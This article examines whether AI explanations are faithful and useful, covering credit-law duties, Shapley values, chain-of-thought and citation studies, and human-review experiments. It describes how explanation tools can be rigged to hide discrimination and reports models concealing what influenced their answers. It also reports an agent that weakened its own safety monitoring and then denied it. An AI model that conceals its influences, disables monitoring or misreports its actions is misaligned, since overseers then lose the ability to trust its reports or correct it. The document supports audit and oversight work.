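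Article 86 of the EU AI Act puts the duty to explain a decision on the deployer, and so do the American laws. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must give an applicant reasons even if it can't get them from the model's supplier, so it has a strong incentive to refuse a model that doesn't provide reasons.

Colorado's Act is more lenient. Developers must give deployers the information reasonably necessary for their notices, but they can withhold trade secrets if they say they are doing so. The deployer must then give the applicant details of the system and its data only if the developer has supplied them. If a developer won't say which outside data its model uses, a lender using the model can comply without telling the applicant anything about those sources, and she can't check whether the data about her are right. She also can't sue the developer under the Act.

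The draft rules are meant to narrow this gap. The August version would require a developer that withholds anything to cite its legal authority for doing so and find another way to convey the required information without revealing the secret. It also advises developers to include instructions, where appropriate, for finding the main factors behind an output. A company that builds its product on another developer's system would have to get that developer's documents and pass them on. The October version goes further by presuming that deployers know their suppliers' sources, the provision the Chamber most wants to remove. If a person asks for her data and the deployer lacks some of the relevant data, the October version would also give the deployer 15 days to send her a list of the third parties that hold it. The Chamber wants 45 days and a list of direct suppliers only.

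Before buying a model, a lender can avoid much of this trouble by giving the developer the files of 20 applicants it has refused and asking for the main reasons and a counterfactual for each. If the developer can't provide these while it is trying to win the lender's business, it is unlikely to do better two years later, when an applicant appeals.

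## Can a system's explanation of its own output be believed?

The reasons a developer gives for the 20 test refusals could all be sensible and still be false. Suppose the model marked some applicants down for where they live, but the software listed their debts as the reason. The applicants do have debts, and debts are a normal reason to refuse a loan, so nobody reading the letters would notice. This explanation is plausible but not faithful, because a faithful explanation reports what produced the output.

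US lenders must give faithful reasons when they refuse credit. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) traces this requirement partly to the law's original purpose. Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain their refusals, which works only if they can't give a harmless reason instead of the real one.

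To tell whether an explanation is faithful, a lender has to compare it with what the model does, because reading the explanation isn't enough. The method is different for scoring models and language models.

### Dividing up the 60 points

High debt and missed payments together lower our applicant's score by 60 points, from 640 to 580, although high debt alone would lower it by only 20 and missed payments alone by only 30. Shapley values, which come from the mathematics of dividing jointly earned revenue, are a popular way to divide such a total among the factors.

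The method starts with the typical applicant's record and changes one fact at a time until it matches our applicant's. It measures how far the score falls at each step, then averages each fact's effect over every possible order of changes.

| Order of changes | Due to high debt | Due to missed payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt first | −20 (640 to 620) | −40 (620 to 580) | −60 |
| Missed payments first | −30 (610 to 580) | −30 (640 to 610) | −60 |
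| Average (Shapley value) | −25 | −35 | −60 |

Whichever fact changes second gets the extra 10 points, so averaging splits them equally. The values always add up to the whole difference, because every order starts at 640 and ends at 580. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, give the general formula, which for a factor i among n factors is:

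value of i = sum over every set S of the other factors of [s! (n − s − 1)! ÷ n!] × [score with S and i changed − score with only S changed]

Here, s is the number of factors in S. With two factors, both weights are ½, so the value for debt is ½ × (−20) + ½ × (−30) = −25.

Shapley values divide a difference fairly among the factors behind it, but they don't predict what happens if one fact changes. Paying off her debts would gain the applicant 30 points, not the 25 she might expect from these numbers, because it would also remove the penalty for the combination.

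They also depend on whom the lender compares her with. Anyone who scores above 600 would be a reasonable choice.

| Comparison applicant | Score | Due to high debt | Due to missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 640 | −25 | −35 |
| High debt only | 620 | 0 | −40 |
| Missed payments only | 610 | −30 | 0 |

All three rows are correct, but a lender using the second would tell her that debt had nothing to do with the refusal. One solution, described in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026), is to average over several applicants who passed. Averaging these three rows gives about −18 for debt and −25 for missed payments.

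The law leaves much of this choice to lenders. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the commentary on Regulation B requires no particular method and offers two examples. One compares the applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the passing mark, and the other with all applicants. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed using Shapley values to compare the applicant with an approved reference profile and reporting the largest contributions. A lender that uses such a method should record which profile it chose and why, since another profile could produce a different letter.

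### Two counterfactuals, both true

Our applicant would have cleared the cutoff with only her debt or only her missed payments. The lender could truthfully mention just one of these problems, but that would suggest that it alone caused the refusal.

Real models allow many more changes. With ten facts there are 55 ways to change one or two of them, and several might clear the cutoff. The lender has to choose which to report, and the best choice depends on what the applicant wants to do. If she plans to reapply, it's more useful to hear about her debt, because she can reduce it but can't undo a missed payment. But if the credit bureau has confused her with someone else, she needs to hear about the missed payments. The lender can tell her both by adding one sentence.

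Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual by rerunning the model with the changed input. But the result applies only to the version tested, so a lender shouldn't rely on it to promise an applicant a loan next year.

### Why the methods disagree

Software called SHAP estimates Shapley values for real models. Ten factors can change in 3,628,800 different orders, so SHAP often uses a sample of the possibilities. An older method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of an applicant's record, runs them through the model and fits a simple formula to the results.

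Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation tools at work, 21 of whom had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One recalled that a bankruptcy counted towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another. When the researchers showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations, in 86 percent of responses the participants relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or admitted they didn't know what to do.

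More recent work on credit data has found the same problem. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) built a model from 32,581 loan applications and explained it with both SHAP and LIME. The two tools shared eight of their ten most important factors but ranked them quite differently, so a letter that gives only the top few reasons could give different ones depending on the tool used.

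Running SHAP twice on the same prediction can even produce different explanations. In an example from *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026), a model confidently predicted that an applicant was a bad risk, but a second SHAP run gave a different set of main reasons. Larger samples should reduce this variation. A lender could also make the software reuse the same random numbers, but that would only hide the problem.

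*SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared SHAP's rankings of predictors across different models of credit card default in Taiwan. The ranks of the strongest and weakest predictors were fairly stable, but some others varied a lot. This is weaker evidence against SHAP, since two models may really rely on different facts. But the reasons a lender gives an applicant could change when it updates its model, even if her circumstances and the decision don't.

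The tests for deciding which explanation is right also conflict. For example, a different applicant would have scored 680 with a clean record. Two credit bureaus report the same default, which lowers her score by 60 points whether one bureau reports it or both do. High debt lowers it by another 30, to 590.

| Reason given | Score if this fact alone is removed | Score if this is the only bad fact |
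|---|---|---|
| First bureau's report of the default | 590 | 620 |
| High debt | 620 | 650 |

If we test a reason by removing it, debt looks more important, because removing one bureau's report of the default changes nothing while the other remains. If we keep only the reason being tested, the default looks more important, because it reproduces 60 of the 90 lost points. Shanklin and colleagues prove that accepted tests of faithfulness can rank explanations in opposite orders like this. They argue that "faithful" doesn't specify exactly what an explanation claims, so the right test depends on the explanation's purpose. That seems correct, so the lender should decide whether "principal reason" means a fact that would have changed the decision or one that contributed most to the score, and then use a test that matches.

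### How to hide a factor

When explanation methods disagree, a dishonest lender can pick the explanation it likes best, and it can also rig the explanation. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack in which the model discriminates against real applicants but treats other data fairly. LIME and SHAP probe a model with artificial records, many of which look unlike any real person's. A model that can detect these records can treat them fairly, so the explanation shows no sign of the discrimination.

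Hwang and colleagues found a subtler method, which leaves the model unchanged and alters only how the explanation software groups the data. For one person in a set of US census data, age ranked as the most important factor in a prediction about income. When they sorted ages into 12 equal bands, age fell to fifth. In some cases it moved by as much as 20 places. Merging White and Black people, or White and Asian people, into a single category could reduce the apparent importance of race to almost nothing.

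This is worrying because analysts commonly sort ages into bands, so an auditor who found it in the lender's software couldn't easily tell whether anyone meant to deceive. Hwang and colleagues show that someone who does want to deceive can choose bands that hide a factor especially well.

A fairly simple defence for an auditor with access to the model is to take real applicants' records, change only the age and see whether the scores change. Grouping in the explanation software doesn't affect this check. The check should also be harder for a rigged model to detect, because a real record with a different age usually still looks like a real person's. However, it can miss indirect discrimination, for example if the model infers age from the length of someone's credit history.

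### From numbers to sentences

If a lender uses a language model to turn a list of contributions into a readable letter, the letter may misstate them. Pratama and Tseng gave a small language model the four factors that mattered most to a prediction, with the direction of each, and told it to write two or three sentences. In the case they examined, the text reversed the direction of three of the four, presenting facts that had lowered the applicant's risk as facts that had raised it.

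One case with a small, dated model doesn't show how often this would happen today. But readers can easily miss the error because the sentences read well. Software can easily catch it by checking each factor in the letter against the original numbers before the lender sends it. Pratama and Tseng conclude that lenders need such a check because careful instructions to the model aren't enough.

### Testing a language model's stated reasons

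Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This text looks like a record of how the model reached its answer. Researchers can't easily read the real process from the model's internal calculations, so they test the text indirectly by adding a hint to the question.

To test whether a model describes its reasoning faithfully, researchers ask it a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably changed the answer, and a faithful account of the reasoning should mention it. The researchers then calculate the share of these switched answers in which the stated reasoning mentions the hint.

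Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known study of this kind in 2025. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in their study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Chen's team also found that models rewarded in training for exploiting hints came to use them more, but mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers. The models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7 percent of these cases for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. Larger models did not do reliably better. Models acknowledged 79 percent of hints framed as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 36 percent of those framed as the model's own earlier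 answer.

These percentages are rough. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39 percent in the Anthropic study and 75 percent in Young's. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reports 59 percent, compared with 7 percent for a DeepSeek model without R1's reasoning training. Young's hints were more explicit, which may have made them easier to mention. Two ways of scoring Young's results gave averages of 70 and 83 percent. But the studies all found that models often leave out something that changed their answer.

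Most people who use these systems see only the final answer, which reveals less than the full reasoning. In a rougher keyword count, Young found that about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 percent of the answers did. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93 percent of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. A loan officer who reads only the model's conclusion could miss an influence that a log of the full reasoning would show.

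The problem also occurs without planted hints, which are artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested models on ordinary yes-or-no questions. A model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, answer yes again when asked whether it is shorter, and give a reasonable-looking argument each time. At least one of those arguments can't be what produced the answer. Models trained to reason did better on this test, but their explanations still weren't entirely faithful.

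### What newer models disclose

*Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most useful recent test, because it covers newer models and counts two kinds of error. The researchers asked models 1,708 questions about trivia and common misconceptions, each with a user's suggested answer added. Each model had to end its response with a line naming any information it had relied on, or "none". The researchers then asked each question four more times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had originally given the suggested answer but gave it at most once in the four reruns.

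| Model | Named the suggestion when it was influential | Named it when it wasn't |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 1% |

When a suggestion influenced their output, nine of the eleven leading models named it in only 1 to 31 percent of cases. GPT-5 mini did so more often, but it also credited suggestions that had made no difference, so users could learn little from its explanations.

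A user who reads "none" also learns almost nothing about whether the suggestion mattered. Claude Opus 5.5 omitted the suggestion in 90 of every 100 cases where it was influential and in 98 of every 100 where it wasn't.

Suggestions rarely swayed these models. Even on the misconception questions, a wrong suggestion led them to adopt its answer at most about 12 percent of the time. These were short factual questions, and nobody knows whether the rates would be similar for a loan file. The concern is that when a model is swayed, its own account is unlikely to reveal it.

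Training can improve this. Zhou and colleagues used the reruns to work out what the last line should have been, then trained four small open models on the corrected lines. They scored the models by averaging their accuracy on influential and non-influential suggestions, so that guessing scores 50 percent. Qwen3-8B rose from 49 to 86 percent. Training it to mention the suggestion in its reasoning did not help its final answers, which stayed at 50 percent. After training on several kinds of information, the model still made mistakes in about one response in six. Training it only on users' suggestions made it worse at reporting when it had relied on the output of a tool.

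Zhou and colleagues advise against relying on these statements alone in high-stakes settings. They recommend removing each piece of information in turn and running the model again. Suppose a broker's note in our applicant's file calls her unreliable, and a language model recommends refusing her. The lender can remove the note and ask for several new recommendations. If most of them favour approval, the note probably made the difference, whatever reasons the model gave.

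### Reasons for rejecting someone

The same approach works for a model that helps to choose between job candidates. If its stated reason for rejecting someone is a lack of management experience, an employer can check whether the CV really lacks it and whether adding it would change the model's output.

Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested small open models on quiz questions. The models chose between films or people described in short profiles, then named something missing from a profile they had ruled out. In about 32 percent of the specific complaints, the profile contained the supposedly missing fact.

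When the fact really was missing, Rastogi added a sentence supplying it to the rejected candidate's profile and asked the model to choose again. In one of three sets of tests, this changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length. In the other two, the difference was too small to rule out chance. In one set, an irrelevant sentence had more effect in the rejected candidate's profile than in the profile of a candidate the model hadn't mentioned. Some of the changes may therefore come from the edit itself rather than from fixing the stated fault.

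Larger models reading real CVs may do better. But the first check is easy enough to do every time, and a recruiter who skips it may reject people for lacking qualifications that their CVs list.

### Citations

AI research tools often attach sources to their statements. These citations point to evidence for a claim but don't describe how the model arrived at it. The model might have produced the claim first and found a source afterwards. This matters less than it does for a loan refusal, because the reader can open the source and judge the claim directly.

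A citation can fail because the source doesn't exist, is about something else, or is relevant but doesn't support the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested research reports written by 14 language models. The links consistently worked and led to relevant pages, but factual support was the weakest point for every provider. Factual support also got worse when the models searched more, even though the links looked as good as before. A reader who only checks that a few links open would miss the unsupported claims.

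*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports results from two other benchmarks. In a 2025 test with 100 research tasks, the share of citations that supported their claims ranged from 78 percent for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94 percent for Claude with search. A memo with 20 citations would have about four unsupported citations at the lower rate and about one at the higher rate. In a 2026 test based on real users' requests, the best system scored 65 percent for citation quality. The two benchmarks used different tasks and scoring, so the lower score doesn't show that the tools got worse.

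The 2026 benchmark penalised errors most heavily in medicine and law. Its results cover general research tools, not products built for lawyers. General chatbots have invented cases that appeared in some court filings. A legal product that retrieves cases from a proper database should rarely do this, but it could still cite a real case for something the court didn't decide, or one that a higher court later overturned. A working link doesn't rule out either mistake, so a lawyer has to read the case.

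### What a self-explanation is good for

A model's account of its own output is most useful as a list of things to check. If a language model's output recommends refusing our applicant and lists undocumented income as the reason, the loan officer can check the file for payslips. If they are there, the officer has found an error, whether or not the stated reason was the real one. If they are missing, the officer has a good reason of her own to ask for them.

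A system's explanation of its own output is poor evidence of what caused that output, even when it sounds candid. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six language models tried to identify a teenager's writing, then learned the right answer and explained their reasoning. The model that described its bias most fluently was also the most affected by it. An organisation investigating a mistake should therefore be wary of treating the system's account of what went wrong as a diagnosis, however thoughtful it seems.

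A system's explanation is also poor evidence of what the system did. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that an agent had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring and then denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Suppose our lender's agent says it checked the applicant's credit report before changing her recorded income. If the software that handles the agent's requests logs each one, an investigator can see whether the agent requested the report. The log is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the model to describe events correctly. To keep that advantage, the lender must store the log where the agent has no permission to change it.

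Checks that rerun a decision also depend on the log, but the log doesn't settle every question about causes. Mahale compared two ways of finding the decisive step in the invented four-step chain described earlier. One finds the step at which the result became inevitable, and the other finds the step that made the most difference. Mahale got different steps from the two methods in 52 of 60 runs. Both methods are reasonable, so an investigator who blames a particular step should say which one she used.

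## Do explanations help people catch the system's mistakes?

A loan officer reviews our applicant's score partly to stop the lender from acting on a wrong one. Developers often supply explanations to help, expecting a wrong score to come with reasons that look bad to someone who knows lending. Explanations could fail to help even if they were all faithful, because the officer might not read them or might be wrongly convinced by them. Researchers have therefore tested explanations on people judging loans, medical scans and news claims. Many of these experiments found that explanations improved decisions, but far fewer found that they helped anyone catch a mistake.

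### Accuracy and error-catching

Suppose a loan officer judges 100 files whose right answers we know, then sees the model's recommendation for each and can change her mind. Her initial judgment matches the model's recommendation on 70 files, and both are right on 60 of them. They disagree on the other 30, where the model is right on 20 and she is right on 10. In total, her initial judgments are right on 70 files and the model's recommendations are right on 80.

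Two rates describe how she handles the disagreements: how often she switches to the model's answer when only the model was right, and how often she keeps her own answer when only she was right.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Switches when the model is right | 15 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Holds firm when the model is wrong | 4 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Right where they agreed from the start | 60 of 70 | 60 of 70 |
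| Total right | 79 of 100 | 81 of 100 |

With explanations, the officer gets two more files right overall but catches one fewer of the model's mistakes. Her accuracy rises because she rejects only two of the model's right answers instead of five. The company selling the explanations could truthfully claim that they improve decisions, but they make the officer less useful to a regulator who wanted her there as a safeguard against the model's mistakes.

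Which rate matters more depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose a recession makes the model less reliable, so that in the next 60 disagreements it is right on 20 files and wrong on 40. If the officer switches and holds firm at the same rates as before, she gets 31 of the 60 right without explanations and 30 with them, so the explanations make her slightly less accurate when the lender most needs a careful reviewer.

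Researchers call these two rates relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. A person who relies on a system appropriately scores well on both, which is difficult because anything that makes a model more persuasive tends to raise the first and lower the second. Someone who accepts every recommendation scores 100 percent on the first and zero on the second.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance in some form. The experimenters tried to improve it with explanations and other methods, which helped in seven studies, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six. The participants were novices in 20 of the 22 studies, so this research is better evidence about the public than about loan officers.

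The two rates also leave out the ten files where the officer and the model made the same mistake. The model's answer matches hers in those files, so an explanation may be her only clue that something is wrong. Researchers can calculate the rates only if they ask people for an answer before showing them the system's. Some experiments record only how often people end up agreeing with a wrong output, a figure that includes people who would have made the same mistake alone.

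### Loans judged with and without explanations

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment close to our example. ("XAI" is short for explainable AI.) In it, 306 people judged ten loan applications, each with 11 facts about the applicant. Everyone decided alone first, then saw the system's advice and decided again. The system was right 70 percent of the time.

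One group saw only the advice. The others could also explore explanations, including Shapley values and counterfactuals. They used a dashboard, a scripted chatbot, a scripted chatbot that drew on the facts participants had first relied on, or a chatbot run by the language model GPT-4.

| Explanations | Switched when the system was right | Held firm when it was wrong | Overall accuracy | Average time |
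|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 57% | 62% | 22 minutes |
| Dashboard | 50% | 29% | 65% | 34 minutes |
| Scripted chatbot | 60% | 23% | 67% | 52 minutes |
| Chatbot using the person's own reasons | 52% | 26% | 64% | 45 minutes |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 48% | 11% | 63% | 62 minutes |

In all four groups with explanations, people kept their own right answers when the advice was wrong much less often than people without explanations did, and these differences were too large to put down to chance. Only the scripted chatbot clearly made people more likely to switch to right advice. The differences in overall accuracy were small enough to be due to chance. People who talked to the GPT-4 chatbot spent almost three times as long as those with no explanations and gave up their own right answers most often.

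He and colleagues suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", the belief that you understand something better than you do. One result fits this well. After each decision, participants named the three facts that had mattered most to them. The GPT-4 group had received the most fluent explanations, but its choices were the worst match for the facts that drove the model, so these participants apparently learned the least about the model from the explanations.

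The percentages are rough because the system was wrong on three applications in ten, so each person had at most three chances to stick with their own judgment when the system was wrong. But the drop appeared in every group that received explanations, so it is hard to dismiss.

The kind of explanation may also matter. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) had 288 people judge eight loan requests with different kinds of help. Explanations that showed how much each fact counted did not improve accuracy. Counterfactual explanations did, although people found them harder to understand. However, the counterfactuals made people rely on the system more when it was right, which is easier to achieve than getting people to notice when it is wrong. The study gives a reason to use counterfactuals, but it is weak evidence that they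 would help a loan officer spot a bad score.

### Radiologists and step-by-step explanations

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from medicine. In the study, 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years' medical experience each diagnosed the same 20 patients. The cases came from an image quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each had a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis instead of picking one from a list.

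One group worked without AI. The other three saw output from GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed. One of these groups saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation. Another saw five possible diagnoses, most likely first, with a short justification for each. The third saw step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

The radiologists who saw step-by-step explanations were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only an answer, and 9.7 points more accurate than those who saw a list. Neither the answer alone nor the list clearly improved accuracy compared with having no AI.

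Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the model's reasoning helped the radiologists identify and correct its errors. Their figures on wrong diagnoses support this only when the explanations are compared with the list.

| What radiologists saw | Accuracy of the model's diagnosis | Followed it when it was right | Followed it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
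| List of five | 65% (first item) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step explanation | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges cover both cases where the accompanying explanation was right and cases where it was wrong. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis 30.4 percent of the time when it came with step-by-step reasoning, and between 25.0 and 30.6 percent of the time when it came as a bare answer. If the reasoning had helped them notice errors, they should have followed wrong diagnoses clearly less often with it than without it.

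The experiment was also too small to settle this question. GPT-4 was wrong about only four of the 20 cases in the step-by-step format and five in the bare format. Participants therefore made only 92 assessments of a wrong diagnosis in one group and 120 in the other, too few to rule out a difference of about ten points in either direction.

Part of the 7.2-point gain probably came from GPT-4's better diagnoses. When it reasoned step by step, it got 16 of the 20 cases right instead of 15. If radiologists follow a correct diagnosis nine times in ten, that extra correct answer alone could raise their accuracy by as much as 4.5 points.

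Spitzer and colleagues checked for this in two ways. They first looked only at cases where the model's diagnosis and explanation were right in all three formats or wrong in all three. Radiologists were right on 94.0 percent of these cases with step-by-step explanations and 89.6 percent with bare answers, and the explanations no longer had a significant effect. They point out that this check leaves out the cases where AI support made the most difference. They then analysed all the cases, adjusting statistically for whether the diagnosis and explanation were right. The step-by-step group still did better, with odds of a correct diagnosis about 1.7 times those of the bare-answer group.

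The explanations may therefore have had some effect of their own, but it looks more like persuasion than help with checking. When GPT-4 gave the right diagnosis for faulty reasons, radiologists accepted it 94.0 percent of the time if they saw the full reasoning, compared with 81.2 percent if they saw only the answer. People who use the reasoning to judge the answer should become more doubtful when the reasoning is bad. Still, the higher acceptance rate was good for accuracy, and some radiologists may have noticed the fault and agreed with the diagnosis anyway.

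The result for the list of five is more surprising, because considering several diagnoses is standard medical practice. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of other possibilities. Another explanation is that GPT-4 failed on different cases in each format, and the wrong diagnoses at the top of its lists may have been more plausible.

### Highlighted scans

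Many medical systems explain an output with a heatmap, which highlights the parts of an image that most affected the output. *Evaluating the clinical utility of artificial intelligence assistance and its explanation* (Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, 2024) tested heatmaps with 35 neurosurgeons, who each graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. The surgeons were right 82.5 percent of the time on their own and 87.7 percent when they saw the system's prediction. Adding the heatmap raised their accuracy to 88.5 percent, a gain that could easily be due to chance.

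In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) report that 31 percent of the changes surgeons made to their decisions because of the explanations were for the worse. Unfaithful explanations are an unlikely cause, because the team had compared 16 methods and chosen this one for how faithfully it reflected the model.

Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Of the 34 that measured the effect on decisions, 23 reported an improvement. But only six explicitly tested whether explanations kept clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Two found that explanations helped, two found that they made the problem worse, one found no effect and one had mixed results. The favourable totals are also somewhat doubtful, because about two-thirds of the studies involved ten or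 fewer clinicians and only eight had a low risk of bias.

Some of the larger experiments had less favourable results. In one, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with added numerical details made them less likely to accept a wrong suggestion. In another, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer less accurately as the explanations became more detailed. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a hospital gave 45 emergency physicians predictions with heatmaps for real patients' chest X-rays, and the physicians did not change their diagnoses.

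Two fairly large studies did find that explanations improved on AI advice alone. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Their balanced accuracy was 83.8 percent with explained predictions and 79.1 percent with unexplained ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of diseased patients correctly detected and the share of healthy patients correctly cleared. Both groups detected 90.4 percent of the disease, so the whole gain must have come from clearing more healthy patients, about 77 percent instead of 68. That spares people needless tests, but it doesn't show that explanations helped anyone find a lesion they would otherwise have missed.

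The other study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, found that average accuracy rose from 79.9 to 82.7 percent among 76 dermatologists. Of these, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. A clinic that adopted the system because of the average could easily employ dermatologists who do worse with it.

A study also cannot show whether explanations help people catch errors if the AI makes none. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (Gomez, Smith and colleagues, 2024) tested 121 clinicians who treat patients remotely. The clinicians were more accurate with an explained AI prediction than with a standard checklist of symptoms. But the researchers wrote the predictions and made every one correct, so a clinician could have scored perfectly by accepting them all without checking. No group saw predictions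 without explanations, so the explanations may have contributed nothing to the higher accuracy.

### Do people read them?

Explanations can't help reviewers who ignore them. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024) recorded where 19 intensive-care physicians looked while they made prescribing decisions in a simulated ward. The physicians spent more time looking at the system's unsafe recommendations than at its safe ones, so they seem to have sensed that something was wrong. But they gave no more attention to the explanations when the advice was unsafe, for any of the four kinds of explanation tested. Physicians who called the explanations useful hadn't looked at them more than the others had.

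Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found the same problem by accident in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* Online participants predicted whether university students would finish their degrees or drop out, saw the system's suggestion, and then answered again. In the second round of the study, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation that told readers to choose the wrong option. They meant it as a test of attention, and 87 percent of participants missed it.

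These people didn't think the explanation was worth reading. They weren't simply careless, since they had all passed an ordinary attention check, and participants did about as well on the task as people in an earlier laboratory study. Participants spent less than five seconds on the system's advice in 44.8 percent of cases. When the suggestion matched their first answer, they took a little over half as long as when it didn't.

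The hidden instruction was in the easiest case, where everyone's first answer was right and the system agreed with it, so skipping the explanation was a sensible way to save time. The habit is dangerous when a reviewer and a system make the same mistake, as happened on ten of our loan officer's files. She has a reason to move on when the system agrees with her, so she is least likely to read the explanation on those files, where nothing else would warn her of the mistake.

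### Does the reviewer add anything?

A reviewer improves on the system only if she corrects more errors than she introduces. With explanations, our officer corrects three errors and introduces two, so she and the model together get 81 files right, compared with 80 for the model alone. Without explanations, she corrects four and introduces five, so the lender would have done better to use the model alone.

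In most of the real experiments, people with the system's advice did worse than the system alone or about as well. In the loan study by He and colleagues, people with the system's advice were right 64.5 percent of the time, while the system was right 70 percent of the time. In the study by Spillner and colleagues, participants improved from 65.5 to 72.3 percent with a system that was right about 73 percent of the time. In the study by Spitzer and colleagues, GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists.

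There are other reasons to keep a reviewer, such as a legal duty or the need for someone who can answer to the applicant. These results also come from short tasks in which many participants had no relevant expertise, and a reviewer may have information that the system lacks, such as that the applicant's employer has just closed. But a lender that employs reviewers to catch mistakes should check that they do, because giving them explanations is little reason to assume that they will.

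### Making it cheaper to check

A reviewer with three hundred scores to get through will check one only if checking is quick or the stakes are high. An explanation can make checking quicker. Take the task of solving a maze, which Vasconcelos and colleagues used in a 2023 study of overreliance. If a system gives only the exit, you have to solve the maze yourself to check the answer, but if it also draws the route, you can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall.

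Many explanations of loan decisions can't be checked the way the drawn route can. If the officer reads that high debt lowered the applicant's score by 25 points, she can't tell from the file whether 25 is right. She could check a statement that the applicant missed two payments in 2025 by opening the credit report, although that explanation is less informative about the model.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested what people do when the evidence is easy to check. They had 208 participants assess eight claims that fact-checkers had investigated, such as the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, a system gave a verdict of true or false and a level of certainty. Participants could open the two documents the verdict was based on without leaving the page. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more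 research. The system was wrong about half the claims.

| What participants saw besides the verdict and documents | Used a right verdict | Used a wrong verdict | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 73% | 36% | 37 points |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76% | 39% | 37 points |
| Explanation of the system's certainty | 71% | 32% | 39 points |

People in all three groups told right verdicts from wrong ones almost equally well (last column). The explanations didn't help, but they also didn't do the harm that explanations did in the loan study. One likely reason is that everyone had the documents. Participants said they had used these in 68 percent of their decisions, more than any other source, and 64 percent opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that offered links to outside pages, only 10 to 28 percent of people clicked on them.

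Among participants who got no explanations, 83 percent opened every document, compared with 55 and 57 percent in the other two groups. The explanations apparently worked as summaries that let some people skip the reading. Skipping it didn't make their judgments worse here, but it might have if the summaries had misrepresented the documents.

The experiment doesn't show how much the documents improved people's judgement, because Warren and colleagues had no comparison group without documents. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants took statistics as a sign that a document was credible. A reviewer who checks a claim against a bad source will feel more confident but be no more likely to catch a mistake.

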